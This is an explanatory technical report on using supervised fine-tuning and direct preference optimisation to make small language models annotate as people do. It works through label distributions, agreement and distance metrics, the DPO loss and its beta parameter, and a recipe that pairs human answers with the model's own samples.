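# Direct preference optimisation for making small language models annotate as people do, and the gaps that remain

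## What does it mean for a small model to annotate as people do?

Annotation means attaching a judgement to an item, in the form of a label, a score or a short written comment. For example, a person reads a forum post and marks it as toxic or harmless, or reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Researchers in linguistics, medicine and the social sciences need thousands of these judgements, some to study the texts themselves and some to train and test software. Human annotation is slow and costs money, so many projects now give part of the work to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) concludes that manual work would have been less efficient in every task it covers, and slightly more accurate in only some of them. It recommends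 using the cheaper models wherever their results are good enough.

A small language model here means one with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), though there is no agreed limit. The obvious attraction of small models is that they are usually cheaper to use. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) estimates that a 100-word paragraph takes up roughly 120 to 150 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. At that rate, 50,000 paragraphs come to between 6 and 7.5 million tokens, not counting the instructions that go with each item.

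Privacy can matter more than price. Hospital notes contain protected health information, and sending them to an outside cloud service requires institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance, as *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) points out. The largest models need more hardware than a dental school is likely to own, but a small one can run on site. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, give repeatability as another reason to use a small model. Companies change and retire the models behind their commercial services, so a researcher may be unable to rerun last year's annotation. A saved copy of a small model, with fixed settings, should return the same label next year.

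### From probabilities to labels

What a language model produces first is a set of probabilities. Given a text *x*, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the only permitted answers are "toxic" and "harmless", one can read the model's probability for each and rescale the two to sum to 1. Most annotation software keeps only the more likely answer and discards the probabilities. One can also get a spread of answers by running the model many times with some randomness and counting the results, or by prompting it to estimate what share of people would choose "toxic".

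Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifts these probabilities by means of examples. Someone collects items together with the answers that people gave, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A human answer adds about 0.1 to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss if the model already gives it probability 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gives it probability 0.1. Wang and Lee, for instance, appended six human scores to each prompt for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and computed the loss on the scores alone. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The SFT loss has no term for answers the model should avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds one by training on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

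### Three things to match

"Annotating as people do" could mean giving the majority label, which most annotators chose. It could also mean reproducing the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. Or it could mean judging and explaining as one particular annotator does. Discussions of "human-aligned" annotation often conflate these, although a model can do well on one and fail at another.

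A real example shows how the majority label differs from the label distribution. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset in which each item has labels from 100 people. Natural language inference asks whether a statement is definitely correct given some context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one item, some men go out for a drink, and a good-looking blonde woman is sitting at the bar. The statement is that the men did not appreciate her figure. Of the 100 annotators, 56 chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral.

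When a hundred annotators split almost evenly between contradiction and neutral, with contradiction slightly ahead, a model that puts 95% of its probability on contradiction is marked correct. A model that puts 55% there is also marked correct, although it matches the split almost exactly and the first model is nearly certain. A model that puts 45% on contradiction and 55% on neutral is marked wrong, even though it is far closer to the annotators than the model at 95%.

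*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a distribution from the same model. One asks the model what proportion of annotators would say yes, and the other draws ten answers and counts them. Across 120 paired comparisons on hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences, with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, asking for the proportion came closer to the human shares 92.5% of the time, but was better at picking the majority label only 28.3% of the time. The prompt for the ten answers asked for the most likely human label, which favoured the majority. Even so, choosing a method by its majority-label score would usually have meant choosing the worse one for the distribution.

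Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran an open competition on learning from disagreement. They scored teams separately on predicting the distribution of annotators' answers and on predicting each identified annotator's answer. In one of their datasets, four annotators rate how similar two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" the ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. No rating has a majority, and the average, 1.25, is an opinion none of the four held. The distribution puts a quarter on each rating but doesn't show who gave which.

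Reducing individual labels to a distribution, and then to a majority label, loses information at each step. Two teams in the competition predicted each annotator's labels and then derived the distribution. The reverse is impossible because a distribution doesn't record which annotator chose which label. Even a full record of who chose what leaves out the reasons. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe two annotators who both notice that a pair of sentences shares most of its words. One considers the overlap enough for entailment, while the other chooses neutral because the statement also contains something that the context does not support.

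### Is the spread real, or just sloppy work?

All this matters only if the 44 people who chose neutral had good reason to. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduces the term "human label variation" for *plausible* variation in annotation, which arises because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or more than one answer is correct. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter suggests that the competing views cannot all hold. The paper argues against the traditional view in machine learning that each item has one true label and that departures from it are noise, which a majority vote removes.

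Plank accepts the majority vote for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but objects that the field uses it for everything, including whether a comment is toxic. The field then scores models by accuracy on the winning label, which doesn't measure how reasonable the rest of the model's probabilities are. Plank also concedes that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem. A sceptic can fairly press on this, since paid crowd workers do click through carelessly.

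Nie and colleagues screened annotators for carelessness. Annotators had to get five easy items right before starting, then pass a training phase. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check with a near-unanimous answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on the checks was removed. Average accuracy on such items was around 92%. Slips are surely more common on hard items than on easy ones, so this doesn't rule out carelessness, but the slip rate would have to be several times higher than 8% to explain a 56/44 split.

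Another approach is to ask the annotators to review the labels. For the VariErr dataset, which Leonardelli and colleagues reused, four people labelled 500 inference items and explained each label, then judged whether every label and explanation was valid. A label that none of them judges valid on review is probably a mistake.

ChaosNLI also shows that the majority label from five annotators can change when more people label the item. In one item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, which became the official answer, but 93 of the 100 later annotators chose neutral. The majority changed for about 25% of the items from one source dataset and 32% from another. Those figures overstate the general problem, because Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of the original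 five annotators had agreed. As a share of the full development sets, the changes come to about 4% and 5%.

### Measuring agreement and distance

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label equals the reference label, usually the majority label. Common labels dominate accuracy, so macro F1 corrects for this by averaging F1 over all labels with equal weight. A label's F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. When Wang and Lee added reworded prompts and similar variations to their training data for an emotion task, accuracy rose from 0.782 to 0.816 and macro F1 rose from 0.497 to 0.638. Much of the gain was presumably on the rarer emotions, which have little effect on accuracy.

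Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators, with an allowance for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels and items were unrelated. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for systematic disagreement. On a rating scale, it can weight large differences more heavily than small ones. Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat values from 0.667 up to 0.8 as tentative.

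Wang and Lee used alpha for their main result. People scored answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service on six criteria, and the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an alpha of 0.577, against 0.246 for the best of the commercial GPT models they prompted. That is a big lead for such a small model, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. They created reworded copies of their data before splitting off the test set, so versions of the same item may be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the score. They also don't compare the people's scores with each other, so it is hard to know how high 0.577 is.

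Like accuracy, alpha can also favour a model that always gives the majority label over one that reproduces the variation in people's answers. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on an item. Two of them picked at random agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and a model that answered 60/40 like the group would agree with a random annotator just as often. A model that always gives the majority label would agree with a random annotator 60% of the time, more often than people agree with each other, because it never takes the minority view.

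To measure the distribution itself one needs a distance. Write *p* for the human shares and *q* for the model's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If humans split 60/40 and a model splits 95/5, the total variation distance is ½(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, so 35 of every 100 votes would have to move for the two distributions to match. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

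Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

In the example, *m* is 77.5/22.5. With natural logarithms, the first sum is 0.077 and the second is 0.118, so the divergence is about 0.097. With base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1, it is 0.141. Some researchers instead report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.31 or 0.37 depending on the logarithm. Nie and colleagues abbreviate this distance as "JSD", which others use for the divergence. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula and logarithm base.

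Neither measure accounts for the order of the ratings. On the alien question, changing a rating of 5 to 4 adds as much total variation as changing it to −5. For rating scales, Leonardelli and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far each vote must move along the scale.

### How far apart are people from each other?

Whether a total variation of 0.35 between a model and people is bad depends on how far apart two groups of people would be, which depends heavily on the size of the groups. If a population splits exactly 60/40 on an item, the distance between two people drawn from it at random is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, and averages 0.48. With two people in each group the average falls to 0.36, and with a hundred in each it falls to about 0.06, even though the population is the same. Any distance between a model and people therefore needs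 a human-to-human baseline, which is the distance between two separate groups of annotators on the same items.

Nie and colleagues asked a fresh set of people for another 100 labels on 200 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two human groups was 0.04 to 0.07, while no model came within 0.2 of the human labels. On one part, the most accurate model, RoBERTa-large, matched the human distribution slightly worse than giving every label equal probability did (0.311 against 0.302). These models were classifiers from 2020, far smaller than today's language models, and nobody had designed them to match a distribution.

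A recent case with much larger models looks better at first. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, had student assistants label 2,184 passages for solidarity or anti-solidarity towards migrants. There are four broad labels (solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed, none) and ten fine-grained ones, which divide the first two by the speaker's grounds. For the model side they combined the votes of three open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters into an ensemble. The total variation distances were these:

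| Comparison | Ten fine-grained labels | Four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| One group of humans with another | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Three-model ensemble with humans | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 alone with humans | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Model predictions shuffled across passages | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Kostikova and colleagues read too much into the numbers when they conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. On the fine-grained labels, the ensemble's 0.49 is close to the 0.45 for people, but no passage had more than five annotators. Splitting them leaves one side with at most two votes, so much of the 0.45 must come from the small-group effect described above. On the broad labels, where people agree more, the ensemble is clearly further from people than people are from one another.

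The ensemble's advantage over single models is also partly arithmetic. Kostikova and colleagues assigned 100% to the one label each single model predicted. The distance for the average of three such votes can never exceed the average of their three distances, so some improvement is likely even if the models disagree on passages where people don't. The shuffled row is better evidence because it shows that the ensemble's votes follow the content of the passage, but it doesn't show that the models disagree on the same passages as people.

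In the same study, GPT-5 predicted the majority label as well as a person but was further from the human distribution of labels. On the main test set, it scored a macro F1 of 0.50 on the fine-grained labels, against 0.48 for the human reference, which compares each annotator with the consensus of the others. Its distance from the human distribution was 0.57, against the human 0.45. Some of that gap arises from forcing all of GPT-5's weight onto one label, but most projects use a model's answers that way.

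Small models fell well short of the human macro F1. Llama-3-8B was the only model in the comparison within the 8-billion-parameter limit that worked from a prompt alone, and its best macro F1 on the fine-grained labels was 0.18. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.28 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 human-labelled passages.

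## How does direct preference optimisation adjust a fine-tuned model?

After SFT on human answers, a model still gets some of them wrong. Suppose an annotator marked a forum post "toxic", and the fine-tuned model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.3, "harmless" 0.5 and "unsure" 0.2. DPO takes "toxic" as the chosen answer and "harmless" as the rejected one, and trains the model to raise the probability of "toxic" relative to "harmless". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for film reviews, summaries and chatbot replies rather than annotation. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so all the models they tested were small by this report's definition.

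### The aim: high reward, close to home

DPO has the same goal as an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but takes fewer steps. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer by how much people would like it. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

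A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, so a language model that chases the score alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score highly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. For a prompt *x*, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

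Here *r(x, y)* is the reward for answer *y*, and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over answers sampled from $\pi$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the same answers. It is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. Beta ($\beta$) is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

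According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, RLHF must keep four models in memory at once, while DPO needs only two (the model in training and the reference model). A lab that chose a small model because its hardware is modest may therefore have enough memory for DPO but not for RLHF.

### From the aim to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the aim above has an exact solution. The best possible model is

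$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by *Z(x)* so that the results sum to 1. *Z(x)* is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers.

Solving the formula for *r* and substituting the result into the aim gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the second is never above 0 and reaches 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no model scores higher than $\pi^*$.

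In the forum example, suppose "toxic" has a reward of 1 and the other two labels have a reward of 0. With beta at 1, the best model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.54, "harmless" 0.33 and "unsure" 0.13. With beta at 0.5, "toxic" rises to 0.76, and with beta at 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. A lower beta reduces the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, so the same reward changes the probabilities more.

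Unfortunately, nobody knows *r*, and *Z(x)* is usually out of reach as well. With three labels it is a sum of three terms, but if the annotation is a written comment, the sum runs over every comment that anyone could write. DPO gets around both problems by reading the formula backwards, as a statement about the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y \mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

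Any model with the same possible answers as the reference is the best model for *some* reward, and this equation gives that reward. The part that depends on the answer, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely, negative for those it has made less likely, and 0 for every answer before training starts.

The next ingredient is a model of how people choose, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser):

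$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The derivation works because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Substituting the backwards formula for both rewards puts the same term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, in each, since *Z* depends on the prompt and not on the answer, and the subtraction removes it.

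What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can work out. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer $y$. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the recorded preference:

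$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. It requires no reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate answers during training. In annotation, the preferred answer $y_w$ is usually one a person gave and the rejected answer $y_l$ often comes from a model, so no one has to compare the two. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the loss depends on which answer was preferred but not on how strongly.

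The shortcut worked well in the original tests. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries from a similar model in which people had picked the better one. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Summaries have no label distribution to match, though, so the result shows little about annotation beyond the fact that DPO can optimise for human preferences with little computation.

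The derivation's exact solution assumes that the model can take on any set of probabilities. Real networks can't, because the same parameters serve every prompt and every answer. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small case where this causes DPO to fail. There are three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter that makes A more likely and B less likely as it increases. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and A mostly wins. Training increases the parameter because that is the only way to lift A above C, so B, the best answer, becomes less likely than before. The average reward also falls, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. An example with one parameter doesn't show how often this happens in a network with billions, but it does show that the mixture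 of comparisons in the data matters, even when every comparison is correct.

### One update, by hand

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, for every pair. Now suppose that some training has brought "toxic" up from 0.3 to 0.4 and "harmless" down from 0.5 to 0.4, with "unsure" still at 0.2. With beta at 0.1, the scaled margin (the quantity inside $\sigma$) is

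$$0.1\times\left(\log\frac{0.4}{0.3}-\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)=0.1\times(0.288+0.223)\approx 0.051$$

The sigmoid of 0.051 is 0.513, so the loss is $-\log 0.513\approx 0.668$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model's implied probability that people would prefer "toxic" to "harmless" is now 51.3%, which is a weak preference for a change that looks substantial.

The gradient gives the direction and strength of the next adjustment. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues obtain, for one pair,

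$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Because the optimiser steps against the gradient, the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front sets the strength of the push and depends on how wrongly the implicit rewards rank the pair. It approaches beta when the rejected answer's reward is much higher, equals half of beta at the start of training, and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen answer's reward moves further above the rejected answer's. In the example it is 0.1 × 0.487, or about 0.049.

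If each label had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a step of size 1 would add 0.049 to the score for "toxic", subtract 0.049 from the score for "harmless" and leave "unsure" unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities would be 0.420 for "toxic", 0.381 for "harmless" and 0.200 for "unsure", and the loss would fall from 0.668 to 0.663. In a real network the scores share parameters, so a step also affects other labels and other items, and sometimes lowers the probability of the chosen answer (likelihood displacement).

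The fading factor is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without such a weight. On the Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote "when" over and over. Log-probability has no lower bound, so unweighted training can keep lowering the probability of the rejected answer, along with that of any ordinary language the two answers share. DPO makes smaller updates on pairs that it has already separated.

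"Wrongly ranked" here refers to how the labels' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not to the probabilities themselves. Suppose that, for a second post, the reference model gives the human's label a probability of 0.1 and the rejected label 0.8. If training moves these to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss is about 0.653. That is lower than the 0.668 in the first example, where the two labels had become equally probable, even though the rejected label is still 3.5 times as probable as the human's.

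Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build on this point to argue more broadly that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the best RLHF model already ranks every chosen answer above the rejected one. This seems too strong. The algebra above doesn't require that condition, and Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the RLHF solution when the model can represent the true reward and the data follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is high enough, the RLHF solution can itself rank the rejected answer above the chosen one.

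Even so, a falling DPO loss does not prove that the model now gives the human's answer. Yang and colleagues add that the push towards the human's label weakens before the model ranks it above the other label. This matters more when beta is larger. For the second post, the sigmoid weight starts at 0.5. By the time the two labels are equally likely, it has fallen only to 0.45 with beta at 0.1, but to 0.11 with beta at 1.

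### What beta does

In the original objective, beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the final loss, it determines how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. A 90% preference needs a margin, after scaling by beta, of $\log 9$, about 2.2. With beta at 1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must grow 9-fold from its value in the reference model. With beta at 0.5 it must grow 81-fold, and with beta at 0.1 by a factor of $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion.

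Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the summaries. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, used 0.01 for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In theory, these values let the model move very different distances from its starting point. In practice, training stops long before the ratio has grown a billionfold, so the distance depends heavily on the number of steps and the learning rate (the size of each step).

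Beta also multiplies the gradient, as the formula above shows, so raising it can move the model further from the reference model, the reverse of its usual effect. Kruzhilov (2026) found this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences between model-written replies, and varying beta at a fixed learning rate. At 0.0005, the lowest beta in the main comparison, the gradient was so weak that the model barely left the reference model. Divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token when beta was 0.002, and fell to 0.54 at 0.01.

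Those settings are far below the usual 0.1, and Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, where the effect is easiest to see. The most common optimisers, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient, which hides part of the effect. So the standard advice that a lower beta allows more movement holds at ordinary settings, but fails at very low ones unless the learning rate is raised.

Comparing losses between runs with different betas can also mislead. The model that gives both labels 0.4 has a loss of 0.668 if beta is 0.1 and 0.574 if beta is 0.5, even though its answers are the same in both cases. A better way to choose beta for an annotation task is to compare the runs on held-out human labels.

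### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends on the two answers only through the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives "toxic" and "harmless" 0.4 each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.04 each and puts the other 0.92 on "unsure". In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe this as one constraint on two unknowns. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the training target requires the chosen answer to become 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet the target, but so do 0.002 and 0.0001, even though the chosen answer's probability has then fallen by 90%.

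The logarithm also makes the margin easier to widen in some ways than in others. Doubling the chosen answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 adds as much to the margin as halving the rejected answer's from 0.02 to 0.01, although the first change is forty times as large. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the rejected answer's probability is close to 0 and the loss is therefore close to its minimum, whatever the chosen answer's probability.

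SFT has no such freedom. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, state the contrast as a theorem. If the SFT loss goes to 0, the probability of the chosen answer goes to 1, which forces the rejected answer to 0. If the DPO loss goes to 0, the rejected answer must go to 0, but the chosen answer need not go to 1. Their proof uses a case with three possible answers and a single preference pair. The probabilities below are theirs, and the losses follow from the formulas:

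| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Third answer | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |
| The SFT optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real model only approaches the zeros. The SFT optimum is also an optimum for DPO, but a DPO optimum need not be an SFT optimum. The DPO optimum in the middle row has a higher SFT loss than the reference model, because the chosen answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, with the difference going to the third answer, which appeared in no pair. The theorem assumes one chosen answer per prompt. If annotators disagree and the training data include both sides, neither loss can reach 0.

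Yin and colleagues then trained six code-writing models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The rejected answers were poorer programs from a pool that people and larger models had written. When the goal was a correct program, SFT alone beat DPO alone on all six models. When the goal was an efficient program, adding DPO after SFT gave the best score on four of the six, but only by one or two problems out of 500.

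Their explanation for the second result is that the best program may not be in the training data, so it can help to let probability move to a third answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to annotation. If the goal is to reproduce the label a particular person gave, any probability that moves to a third label is lost.

A weakness of SFT is that its loss contains no reference model. Wang and colleagues show that SFT and DPO both amount to learning an implicit reward, but that in ordinary SFT the reference term is a constant and vanishes from the gradient. Only the learning rate and the number of steps then limit how far the model drifts. This also affects DPO, which uses the model after SFT as its reference and so measures every change from a starting point that has already drifted. When Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT and ran DPO on pairs of chatbot replies as before, the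 final model's win rate rose, in the best case from 15.6% to 21.5%.

How tightly the DPO loss constrains a model's probabilities in an annotation task depends on the form of the answer. If there are only two labels and the fine-tuned model puts practically all its probability on them, their probabilities must sum to about 1, so the ratio between them determines both. With three labels, the ratio between two of them no longer determines their individual probabilities, because the third label's share can vary. Written comments leave far more freedom, because each pair covers only two of the many possible texts.

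## What does pairing human answers with the model's own answers teach?

DPO needs pairs of answers, and most annotation projects don't have any. They have items with answers from people, and SFT has already used those. The recipe gets its pairs from the fine-tuned model:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the human answers.
2. Sample an answer to each item from that model.
3. Pair the two, with the human answer as the chosen one and the model's as the rejected one.
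4. Run DPO, with the fine-tuned model as the reference model.
5. If it seems worthwhile, sample fresh answers from the new model and repeat.

Nobody has to annotate anything new, so the only extra cost is computing time.

In the forum example, half of the sampled answers are "harmless", which gives the pair worked through above. But three in ten are "toxic", the same as the annotator's answer, so the chosen and rejected answers are identical. The margin is then 0 whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from the pair. This happens often with short answers, and more often as the model improves. Xie (2026), in *FormulaSPIN*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write spreadsheet formulas, using its own formulas as the rejected answers. In the first round, 71% of the model's formulas matched the reference formula exactly, and by the fourth round 76% did.

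### Preferred by assumption

Unlike the summary pairs that Rafailov and colleagues used, these pairs don't come from anyone comparing the two answers. The human answer is marked as preferred because a human gave it, so training pushes the model to answer more like the human source, which isn't necessarily better.

The human answer in a pair is not always the better one. Xie checked 500 reference formulas from the spreadsheet data by hand and found that about 18% could have been shorter or more idiomatic. In one case the reference was A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 and the fine-tuned model had written SUM(A1:A5). Pairing these by the recipe would teach the model to prefer the clumsier formula. Similarly, if an annotator mistakenly marks an abusive post "harmless" and the model labels it "toxic", DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong label.

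This is less of a problem for annotation than for spreadsheets, because the goal is to answer as people do, and people sometimes make mistakes. The bigger worry is written comments, which have a style the model can copy, unlike bare labels. "Like the human source" covers every difference between people's comments and the model's, including length, abbreviations and typing errors. A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning to write eight words instead of forty, as annotators do, without getting any closer to their judgement.

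### The ideal result

One can work out exactly what the recipe would produce under ideal conditions. Suppose that for a given item the chosen answers come from a distribution *p* and the rejected answers come, independently, from a distribution *q*. Take any two different answers, *a* and *b*. The pair with *a* chosen and *b* rejected turns up with frequency *p(a)q(b)*, and the reverse pair with frequency *p(b)q(a)*. Among all pairs of these two answers, the share in which *a* is the chosen one is therefore

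$$s=\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+p(b)\,q(a)}$$

The average DPO loss on these pairs is $-s\log\sigma(m)-(1-s)\log(1-\sigma(m))$, where *m* is the scaled margin between *a* and *b*. It is lowest when $\sigma(m)=s$, which means

$$m=\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

The margin is also the difference between two implicit rewards, $\beta\log\rho(a)-\beta\log\rho(b)$. So if every answer's implicit reward equals $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant, all the pairs reach their lowest loss at once. Solving for the trained model gives

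$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove the same formula in a different way. Their proof doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which matters here because nobody chose between answers. DPO treats $\log(p/q)$ as a reward. This measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen source than of the rejected one.

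In the recipe, the rejected answers come from the reference model, so $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If beta is also 1, the reference model cancels and the trained model is exactly *p*. Suppose 60% of annotators would call the forum post "toxic", 30% "harmless" and 10% "unsure". "Toxic" beats "harmless" with frequency 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and loses to it with frequency 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. DPO therefore multiplies the ratio of "toxic" to "harmless" by 0.30/0.09, or 3.33, which takes it from 0.6 in the reference model to 2, the ratio among the annotators. Pairs that point in opposite directions are not a defect here, because the model learns the shares from how often each direction occurs. (Beta is nearly always below 1 in practice, and the optimum then overshoots *p*.)

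This is a reassuring result, but it depends on several assumptions:

- **Unlimited data.** The formula needs the true shares for each item, and most datasets have between one and five labels per item. If an item has a single label, *p* for that item is 100% on that label. Any spread has to come from the network treating similar items alike when people labelled them differently.
- **Full coverage.** Every answer that people give must also turn up on the rejected side, and the reverse. Three labels can meet this condition, but written comments can't, since almost all possible comments appear in no pair.
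- **Enough capacity.** The network must be able to represent the ideal distribution for every item at once, and training must find it.
- **Honest sampling.** The rejected answers must follow the reference model's own probabilities. If the software always takes the most likely answer, or samples at a low temperature (a setting that favours likely answers), *q* is no longer the reference model.

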